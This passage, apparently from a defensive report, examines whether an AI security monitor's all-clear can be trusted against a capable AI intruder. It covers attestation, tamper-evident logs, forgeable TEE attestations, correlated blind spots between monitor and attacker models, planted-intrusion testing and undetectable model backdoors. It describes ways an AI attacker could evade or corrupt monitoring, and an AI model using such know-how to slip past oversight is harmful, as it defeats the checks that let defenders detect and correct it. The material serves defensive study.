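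Birkholz and colleagues describe the aim as showing that a system is in a good state "(for some value of 'good')". In practice, good means that the fingerprints match the list. If the approved kernel contains a flaw that nobody has noticed, its fingerprint still matches. The measurements also date from when the machine started, so an intruder who exploits the flaw on Wednesday doesn't change a fingerprint taken on Monday. Restarting the machine may remove the intruder, but the flaw will still be there. If the monitor is an AI model, its fingerprint can show which model the server loaded, but not whether that model reads logs well or has a hidden fault from its training.

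Attestation stops intruders who could fake an all-clear only by replacing the monitor, or the software beneath it, before the machine starts. Other intruders could still fake one by taking over a running monitor or feeding it false telemetry.

### What a proof covers

Attestation would be more useful if the approved software had no flaws to exploit. Klein, Andronick and colleagues gave a mathematical proof of something close to this for seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Their paper, *seL4*, describes a version with 8,700 lines in the C programming language and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written almost directly in the processor's own instructions. The proof, which a computer checked at every step, shows that the C code does what a precise specification requires.

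Later work extended the proof. According to the seL4 project, some configurations now have a proof that the executable matches the C code. Other proofs show that the specification enforces security, meaning that a program running on the kernel can't alter another program's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources or obtain its secret data. The proof about the executable is a second answer to Thompson, because nobody has to trust the compiler if a separate tool has verified its output. Anderson's study had offered this as one of two options.

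seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. The proofs take for granted that the assembly code is correct, about 340 lines of it on Arm processors, and that around 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state. They assume that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The proof about secrets doesn't cover what a program might learn by timing how long operations take.

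The project says that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware. This is strong evidence that the proof works and that its assumptions deserve suspicion. A capable attacker can also read about these defects and start by looking for more in the same places.

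The seL4 kernel can stop a compromised web server from altering the memory of a monitor on the same machine. The proof of this is very useful, but it doesn't show that the monitor is correct. Proving that the monitor recognises intrusions would require a mathematical definition of an intrusion, which no one has.

Proofs of this kind have taken experts years to write, so help from AI could make them much more common. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the program that checks a proof applies the same rules whoever wrote it. The seL4 project uses a proof assistant designed to keep the trusted part of that program small. But if an AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three can be consistent and still leave out the property the defender needed. A person therefore has to read the specification and the assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

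### Where the chain ends

Each of these methods relies on a layer below it, and ultimately on companies and physical security. The chip maker issues the keys that sign attestations, the cloud company operates the machine, and guards and locks keep strangers away from it.

Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on this hardware, reviews two research results from September and October 2025. In both, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could obtain the signing keys and forge attestations. The forgeries passed Intel's standard checks, and the October ones passed at the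 highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the October attack also affects AMD's technology and can be used against Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

Intel and AMD both responded that these products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. According to the post, no software update can remove the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware does.

An AI that has broken in over a network can't touch a server, so it would need a human accomplice for this, and a well-guarded data centre makes that difficult. But a genuine attestation doesn't necessarily show which building the processor is in. At the time of the post, Google's cloud attestations for these environments carried no Google signature tying the processor to its premises, so a machine in somebody's basement could produce one that looked the same. A verifier that accepts any genuine processor therefore depends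 on the physical security of every such processor in the world. Intel had published a method for operators to sign for particular machines, but had not yet released the tools.

The post also finds that customers of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all end up trusting the operator. Google, for instance, publishes its firmware as a signed executable, but not the source code. Outsiders can confirm that they have the file Google intended, but they can't rebuild it, so they can't apply a test like Wheeler's.

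Running the same monitor with several operators and comparing the results reduces dependence on any one of them. A single honest operator is then enough to expose a false report, provided the monitor always gives the same output for the same input. Language models often don't unless someone sets them up to do so. The telemetry also becomes harder to keep secret, because every operator receives a copy and any of them could leak it. And if an intruder altered the telemetry before it was copied, even honest operators will all report the same false all-clear.

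## Keeping records that an intruder cannot rewrite unnoticed

An intruder who controls a machine can usually edit the logs stored on it. In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and created hundreds of false ones. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and reported in *Black Tulip* (2012) that most of the logs were on servers the intruder had taken over, and that someone had tampered with them. Suspicious entries still had some use as evidence, but Fox-IT could conclude nothing from their absence.

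A tamper-evident log is a record that lets someone with the right information detect later changes to earlier entries, but it doesn't prevent those changes.

### Chaining the entries together

The main tool is the cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint that attestation uses to identify a program. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find another input with the same hash as a given input, and trial and error would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

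In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

Changing entry 500 changes $h_{500}$, which changes $h_{501}$ and every hash after it. But an intruder who controls the machine can recalculate the whole chain, so someone out of the intruder's reach has to keep a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash and its entry number. A checkpoint takes up little more than 32 bytes, and its holder can learn practically nothing about the entries from it.

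Whoever holds a hash of the records doesn't need a computer to keep it. In 1995, Surety, a company that grew out of Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's research on time-stamping documents, began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the classified pages of the *New York Times*. Anyone rewriting those records unnoticed would also have had to alter the surviving copies of the newspaper.

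### Replacing and erasing the keys

A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it. The machine can tag each later entry with a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the entry and a secret key. Someone without the key can't produce a correct code, but an intruder who takes over the machine finds the key there.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee dealt with this in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). In their scheme, the machine regularly calculates a new key from the old one, using a function that nobody can run backwards, and then erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in on Wednesday finds Wednesday's key but can't use it to forge Tuesday's tags. A verifier on another computer keeps the first key and can calculate all the later ones from it to check every tag.

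Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), which they expanded in 1999, combines these changing keys with a hash chain and replaces the key after every entry. The scheme also encrypts the entries, so an intruder can't read the log to find out whether the machine recorded the break-in.

Both designs depend on the machine erasing its old keys, which is hard because operating systems and backups make copies of memory. The verifier also has to be well protected, since anyone who steals the first key from it can forge the entire log.

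### An example with 1,000 entries

Suppose an intruder takes full control of a server just after it writes entry 1,000, and someone outside holds a checkpoint from entry 900. The table shows which changes the outsider can detect if the log is only a hash chain, and which they can detect if the server also kept replacing its key and erasing the old one while the outsider held the first key.

| What the intruder does | Hash chain only | Hash chain and erased keys |
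|---|---|---|
| Changes, removes or reorders anything in entries 1–900 | Detectable | Detectable |
| Changes entry 950 | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Removes entries 951–1,000 and writes others in their place | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Removes entries 951–1,000 and lets the log end there | Only if the outsider expects more entries | Only if the outsider expects more entries |
| Writes a false entry 1,001 | Not detectable | Not detectable |

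Entries 1–900 are safe because no altered version of them will produce the hash that the outsider holds. For entries 901–1,000, the intruder can recalculate the chain but not the tags, because the keys no longer exist.

An intruder needs no keys to cut off the end of the log. Di Ma and Gene Tsudik pointed out this weakness of earlier designs in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2009). As a simple precaution, the server can write an entry every minute even if nothing has happened, so that a log ending early is a warning. More frequent checkpoints also help. If the outsider had one from entry 1,000, they could detect any change to the first thousand entries.

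These methods can't stop the intruder from writing a false entry 1,001. The intruder has the current key and controls the program that writes the log, so the false entry gets a correct hash and a correct tag. Schneier and Kelsey accepted this limit and aimed only to protect entries made before the takeover. If the outsider collects another checkpoint at entry 1,100, it will protect the hundred entries written since the takeover from being changed, even if they are all false.

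The defender also doesn't know that the takeover happened at entry 1,000, because the log looks the same before and after it. If entry 998 records the strange login that let the intruder in, the intruder can't remove it unnoticed. This is the main value of such a log to someone judging an all-clear, though a very capable intruder may get in without leaving any such entry.

### Trees and outside witnesses

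Proving that one entry belongs to a long hash chain can mean going through a large part of the log. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) uses a tree instead. With eight entries, the logging server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four, then two, and finally one, the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines these with the hash of entry 3 and checks that the result is the root.

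The proof needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof took about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The server can also prove that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged.

The server digitally signs each root with its private key and publishes it as a checkpoint. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Unlike the verifier of a message authentication code, someone who can check a signature can't forge one, so the server can safely have many outside witnesses. The witnesses need to compare checkpoints with one another, because a server under an intruder's control could otherwise show one history to the security team and another to everybody else.

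The calculations need little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009. At that speed, it would process a day of events from Canale's simulated network in four minutes.

The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google specified in 2013, after the DigiNotar break-in. Public logs record website certificates as companies issue them, and Chrome and Safari now reject new certificates that don't come with a signed promise of inclusion from such logs. A false certificate can still get into a log, which proves only that the certificate is there. The website's real owner can expose the fraud by searching the logs and finding a certificate they never requested.

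### Unaltered records and true records

These methods can all show that a record has not changed since the machine wrote it, but the record's accuracy depends on whether the sensor and the machine were working correctly at that moment. An unaltered log can also be badly incomplete, because a hash chain does not show that a sensor was switched off or that an event never reached the log.

Certificate Transparency can catch some false entries because the owner of the website named in a certificate knows whether they requested it. Similarly, an employee who sees a login under their own name knows whether they logged in. But most telemetry consists of program starts, network connections and file accesses that no human remembers, so nobody can contradict a false entry from memory.

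Defenders can also reread unaltered records. If a monitor misses a break-in and researchers later publish a signature for that attack, the defender can search the old entries for it, provided they still exist. Espionage went undetected for so long in Mandiant's cases that a defender worried about patient intruders needs to keep at least several months of logs.

### Copies elsewhere and one-way links

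Checkpoints reveal that somebody changed the log, but they can't restore the original. For that, the defender needs a copy on another machine. Ideally, the server sends each entry there within seconds, before an intruder can take control and stop it. The central server that collects the copies becomes an obvious target, and it adds little protection if it belongs to the same Windows domain as the machines sending them. Giving it separate administrators and accounts costs money and makes it more awkward to use, so organisations are tempted not to.

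In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who was helping to run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, noticed an intruder and connected printers and recorders to the incoming lines. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), he explains that he wanted equipment the intruder couldn't see, even with full control of the computer. The printers put the intruder's commands on paper, where the intruder couldn't erase or change them from the computer.

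A modern one-way link, or data diode, does the same thing faster. It is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the hardware, rather than a program's settings, prevents anything from travelling back. An intruder on the sending side can't log in to the collector or read or delete its records. This protects unusually well against a highly capable AI attacker, because skill at finding software flaws doesn't create a return path.

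A data diode has several drawbacks. The receiver can't ask for a lost message again, so the sender has to repeat everything or accept gaps. Analysts on the receiving side can't query the original machines, and they have to bring in software updates by another route, which may let an attacker in. A monitor on that side needs its own computers and a separate way to report to the manager, perhaps by telephone. The receiving program still processes data that the intruder may have written, so it should be as small and simple as Anderson wanted his reference monitor to be. The diode also does nothing to correct log entries that were false when they were sent.

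### Whether the cryptography holds

So far the intruder has had to work around the cryptography. An attacker as capable as the best AI models might break it instead. In 2026, models found new attacks on several cryptographic schemes.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to give the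 intended protection.

The attack works only on HAWK, which nobody had deployed, so it puts no existing log at risk. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. The attack still weakens a common reason for trusting a new signature scheme, which is that human experts have tried for a couple of years to break it and failed.

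Google DeepMind's two results, from November, concern RSA, a much older signature scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the work needed to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and found an easier way to factor such keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that each forgery still takes four billion queries. Factoring a key would be worse for a log than forging a signature, because it gives the attacker the private key, which can sign any number of false checkpoints.

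Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both methods. US standards ruled out 1024-bit keys for new signatures more than a decade ago, so the danger is to old equipment that still uses them. The safety margin of those keys is shrinking. In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

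The most serious finding is also the vaguest. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in anyone's software. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency.

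Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from official advice. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of classified systems to look for certain algorithms. Valsorda (2026) concluded from the list, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". A large share of the signatures on the internet use these curves, especially one called P-256. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives and would probably have produced a similar list without any new attack. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken.

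Browser makers are acting before confirmation. Chrome will stop trusting certificate companies' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to a security newsletter, BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). Valsorda's reading is an inference, but a defender choosing a signature scheme for a new log has little reason to rely on it being wrong.

### Hashes and signatures in the same log

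These findings threaten signatures much more than hashes. Hash chains, hash trees, key replacement and the usual message authentication codes all rely on hash functions. In July, Anthropic reported improved attacks on only two hash functions, Poseidon and SHA-1, and the improvements were less than tenfold. Researchers had already shown in 2017 that SHA-1 was unsafe, and no new log should use it.

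The joint statement doesn't mention hash functions, but it exempts NIST's post-quantum standards. One of these, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built entirely from standard hash functions, including SHA-256. A method for finding a second input with the same hash as a given one would probably damage SLH-DSA too, so the exemption is good indirect evidence that hash chains are safe from an intruder who arrives after the entries exist. The evidence is weaker for an attacker who could influence the entries beforehand, because the log's security then also depends on the difficulty of finding any two inputs with the same hash, which SLH-DSA's designers deliberately avoided relying on.

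Certificate Transparency uses the hash function SHA-256 for its trees, but its 2013 specification also requires logs to sign with either P-256 or RSA keys of at least 2048 bits. If P-256 fails, an attacker could forge a log's signed promise to include a certificate, and a browser that checks only the signature would accept it. Anyone who looked in the tree would find the certificate missing. Attestation is exposed to the same forgery because a remote reader can check only the signature.

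A company's own logs can depend less on signatures. A witness who received a checkpoint directly and stored it safely doesn't need to check its signature again, so a later forgery can't replace it. For checkpoints that have to travel over a network, the server can sign with two schemes based on different mathematics, so a forger must break both. Old checkpoints need a new signature or an outside copy before their signature scheme is broken, because afterwards a genuine signature from 2024 may look the same as one forged last week.

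Replacing signature schemes is worthwhile, but it protects against the more expensive attack. Finding the HAWK attack cost about 600 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened network. An attacker who takes over the logging server doesn't need to forge its signature, because the server will sign whatever the attacker writes from entry 1,001 onward.

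## Choosing and testing the AI that reads the records

Even if the records are true and complete, an all-clear still depends on the model chosen to read them. People have had longer to study the failures of an older, weaker model. One of the strongest models will understand more of what it reads, but it may come from the same company as the attacker, or even be a copy of the attacker. For example, investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

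### What a stronger model adds

Stronger models are usually better at telling attacks from harmless events. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested GPT-5 on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, and found it 98% accurate. It recognised 48 of the 50 attacks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 43 and also mistook 18 of the 50 harmless alerts for attacks. GPT-4o-mini's performance isn't far from that of humans. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real incidents and 70% to 80% of false alarms, though on different alerts.

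A stronger model may also be harder to fool. An attacker can try to persuade a monitor through text in the records. In Canale's tests, this worked much less often on Gemini 4 than on a smaller Gemini model.

But how a defender uses a model can matter more than how strong the model is. When Canale let the models close alerts freely, Gemini 4 lost 31% of the detected attacks and the smaller model lost 44%. When fixed rules limited which alerts they could close, 25 attacks depended on the model's decision, and Gemini 4 lost none of them and the smaller model one. In a later set of simulations, though, Gemini 4 lost 4 of 23. Tsegai and colleagues ran their improved design on an open model with only 9 billion parameters. It scored 0.952, compared with 0.958 for their main model, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

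A smaller model trained for the job can even outperform larger general-purpose ones. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike trained a 30-billion-parameter model on real, human-labelled alerts from Windows computers. It was 82.6% accurate, significantly better than the leading general-purpose models. Real alerts seem to be much harder than the 100 in the earlier test.

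A small model has practical advantages too. The defender can run it on a few isolated computers, such as those behind a one-way link, and keep the same copy for years. If the defender rents a model over the internet, the provider can change it at any time.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The main argument against a strong monitor is that it may overlook what a strong attacker overlooks. If the attacker classifies some activity as too ordinary to attract attention, a similar model reading the logs may classify it the same way.

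Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only two percentage points on these questions, and by seven on another set.

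Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. Every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for one of Meta's Llama models. But the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, getting 51% right while the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

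None of these models were reading logs or trying to hide anything. The results suggest that a monitor and an attacker from the same model family will share blind spots, but they don't show how many. They also don't show that a monitor would deliberately protect an attacker from its own family. An owner who worries about that has another reason to choose a monitor from a different developer, though switching developers does little to prevent shared mistakes.

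### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers encountered the same problem with N-version programming, long before language models. In this technique, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Failures are correlated when two checks fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

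Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar readings justify launching an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

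The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output in more than 99.9% of cases. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the versions are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same case is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

If the versions failed independently, we would expect about 126 joint failures in a million cases, given the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured. They counted 1,255, including two in which eight versions failed together.

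Some of the shared mistakes came from the geometry. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so separating the teams hadn't prevented these faults.

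Knight and Leveson warned that their experiment covered one small program, and that N-version programming might still be useful. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

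Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They tested 48 working versions, written by five coding systems in three programming languages. They observed 429 joint failures, where 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. But nearly a third of the groups still failed in some cases, averaging about 416 failures each, because voting had removed the unusual mistakes but not the common ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit. Combining five AI-written versions raised average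 reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A defender with several monitors should therefore investigate if any of them raises an alarm, rather than wait for a majority. This causes more false alarms. It also won't catch attacks that all the monitors miss, and comparing their explanations may not help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that checks for contradictions fail when models share a mistake that is consistent with the rest of their output.

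### How much a second monitor helps

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this history to security, where AI models now write software, defend it and attack it to find its flaws. Ghanem argues that models with a common origin may leave a flaw in the code, miss it in operation and fail to test for it, for the same reason each time. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiment, and Ghanem says nobody has yet measured the effect across all three roles.

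Ghanem uses a model of shared failure from the 1980s, which also works for two monitors. Let $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$ be the chances that each monitor misses attack $x$. If they err independently on any given attack, then over all attacks

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[t_1]\,E[t_2] + \text{Cov}(t_1, t_2)$$

where $E$ is an average over attacks. The covariance, $\text{Cov}$, is positive if the attacks that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that one attack in ten is hard, and that each monitor misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each monitor then misses 5% of attacks. Multiplying 5% by 5% suggests that both will miss 0.25%, but they actually both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 2.5% of all attacks.

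The correlation between the monitors' misses, $r$, is a convenient way to describe how far they overlap. If both monitors miss a share $m$ of attacks, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

The table gives the results for two monitors that each miss 5%, applied to the 200 intruders in the earlier example of 20,000 networks.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both monitors miss | Intruders missed, out of 200 |
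|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 0 or 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | about 3 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 5% | 10 |

Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 makes the pair nearly seven times worse than two independent monitors would be, though still about three times better than one monitor alone.

A defender can use a weak model and a strong one together instead of choosing between them. Suppose the main monitor misses 5% of attacks. If a weak second monitor misses 20%, and its misses are independent of the first's, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second monitor were as good as the first but their misses had a correlation of 0.3, 1.7% would get past both. Real monitors won't be fully independent, since an attack that leaves almost no trace is hard for any monitor to spot. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker model's mistakes will overlap less with those of a strong one. The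 main drawback is false alarms. A second monitor that flagged 36% of harmless alerts, as GPT-4o-mini did, would create a lot of work.

Ghanem lists six things that two models can share:

- training data
- an ancestor model
- training methods and developer
- tools and instructions
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

Buying from another company mainly changes the third, since most companies train on much the same public text. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring independence directly, by dividing a checker's miss rate on flaws made by one model by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 means independence. A defender could apply this test to an all-clear by comparing the monitor's miss rate on simulated attacks run by its own family of models with its miss rate on other attacks.

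Having a model review its own work is a poor substitute for a second monitor. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, a model that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. When the model asked itself checking questions, it corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. A separate judge that weighed the decision against a written challenge corrected 31 errors and introduced none. The judge used the same underlying model, so this arrangement can catch careless reasoning but probably can't catch errors that come from something the model doesn't know.

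### Testing with planted intrusions

A defender can measure a monitor's miss rate by staging break-ins and counting how many it reports. If the monitor misses a share $m$ of such attacks and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches all of $n$ attacks is

$$(1-m)^n$$

A monitor that misses 1% of attacks has a 4.9% chance of catching 300 in a row. If a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test, the defender can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. After $n$ trials without a miss, the upper limit at that confidence is about $3/n$, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

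Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* shows where this stops working. Software on which lives depend must fail so rarely that no practical amount of testing could confirm it meets the standard. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates either. Monitors are easier to study because they fail more often. Two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks should both miss the same attack about once in 300 trials if they are independent, and about five times if the correlation between their misses is 0.3.

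The limit of 1% applies only to attacks like the planted ones, and the miss rate for other attacks can be much higher. Canale's simulation had sixteen types of attack when Canale adjusted the detection rules, and Canale added ten more afterwards. The detector that combined evidence across linked accounts and machines missed 3% of attacks of the older types and 70% of the new ones.

Triage models have the same weakness. Canale trained a small language model without showing it the ten newer types, and it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about them. Canale then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model did worse in all six separate runs, wrongly closing between 43% and 86% of those alerts. A second round of ordinary training from labelled examples reduced the figure to 13%. The model also stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, so its stated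 confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

Repeating one attack 300 times reveals little about other attacks, so variety matters as much as the number of trials. The planted attacks should include some that the people who built and trained the monitor have never seen. Ghanem adds that defenders should keep the test cases secret and change them regularly, because an attacker who knows them can prepare for them. Each new version of the model also needs new measurements, which gives an older monitor another advantage. A defender who keeps the same model for two years can accumulate thousands of trials.

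Even a short exercise can be useful. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which the institute used several leading AI models to test a copy of its own cloud research platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the original but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a five-step way to do this for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

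A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has sensors on the machines, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't say how much either system missed, so the exercise doesn't give a miss rate. But it does show that a lack of alerts from the basic system had been very weak evidence that there was no intrusion. AISI spent less than £1,000 on model costs, plus staff time, to learn this and fix the flaws it found.

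### Faults that tests can't find

Tests with planted intrusions measure a monitor's ordinary mistakes, but they can't rule out a backdoor. This is a fault that someone has deliberately hidden in the model, and it changes the model's answer only when the input contains a secret signal. A monitor with a backdoor could score perfectly in 300 trials and still give an all-clear whenever the attacker included the signal.

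Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a model can hide a fault that no efficient test will find. "Efficient" here means that the test finishes in a feasible amount of time, and the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in that time. There are two main results, for different kinds of inspection:

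- **The defender can only put inputs to the model and read its answers.** Any model can then carry a hidden fault, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Without the secret key, the defender can't feasibly find even one input on which the faulty model and the original differ.
- **The defender can also examine the model's internal numbers and its training data.** Goldwasser and colleagues proved this much stronger result only for two simple kinds of model, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about hidden patterns in random data are hard. Their proof doesn't cover large language models, but it doesn't show that they are safe either.

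Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a fault of the first kind can survive further training. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a fault, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the secret signal changes an input. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the fault to withstand it.

This method requires the attacker to be involved in making the model, so an AI that only breaks into a network afterwards can't use it on a monitor that is already trained. This favours an older monitor, because an AI can't have planted a fault in a model that was finished and locked away before that AI existed, although a person could have. The result also depends on a cryptographic problem being hard to solve. AI models are finding weaknesses in cryptography, but solving this problem would help the defender because the proof would no longer hold.

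Some hidden faults are easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples can't install a secret rule unless the rule is learnable from labelled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many such examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The defender still has to get examples of the secret signal, perhaps from an earlier incident. The proof also doesn't cover the faults from 2022, which enter the model in other ways.

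### Removing a fault without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to remove faults without detecting them. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by $n$. The program is wrong for a random 15% of inputs, and nobody knows which. To add $x$ and $y$, the user chooses a random number $u$ and proceeds as follows:

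1. Ask the program for $x + u$.
2. Ask it for $y - u$.
3. Ask it to add the two answers. The $u$ cancels out, leaving $x + y$.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

Each attempt uses the program three times and so fails at most 45% of the time. With enough attempts, the most common answer is almost always correct. An attacker who corrupts the program's answer for one particular pair of numbers gains almost nothing, because the program hardly ever receives that pair.

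The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extended it to models that predict something close to a linear or polynomial formula, and to some yes-or-no questions, such as those a short decision tree can answer. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models. Nobody knows of a similar structure in the question of whether a day's logs contain an intrusion, so at present this method can't clean a monitor.

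### Leaving less to the monitor

A defender who can't rule out a hidden fault can still limit the damage it could do. Ghanem points out that tools with fixed rules don't share a language model's blind spots, but that their coverage is limited.

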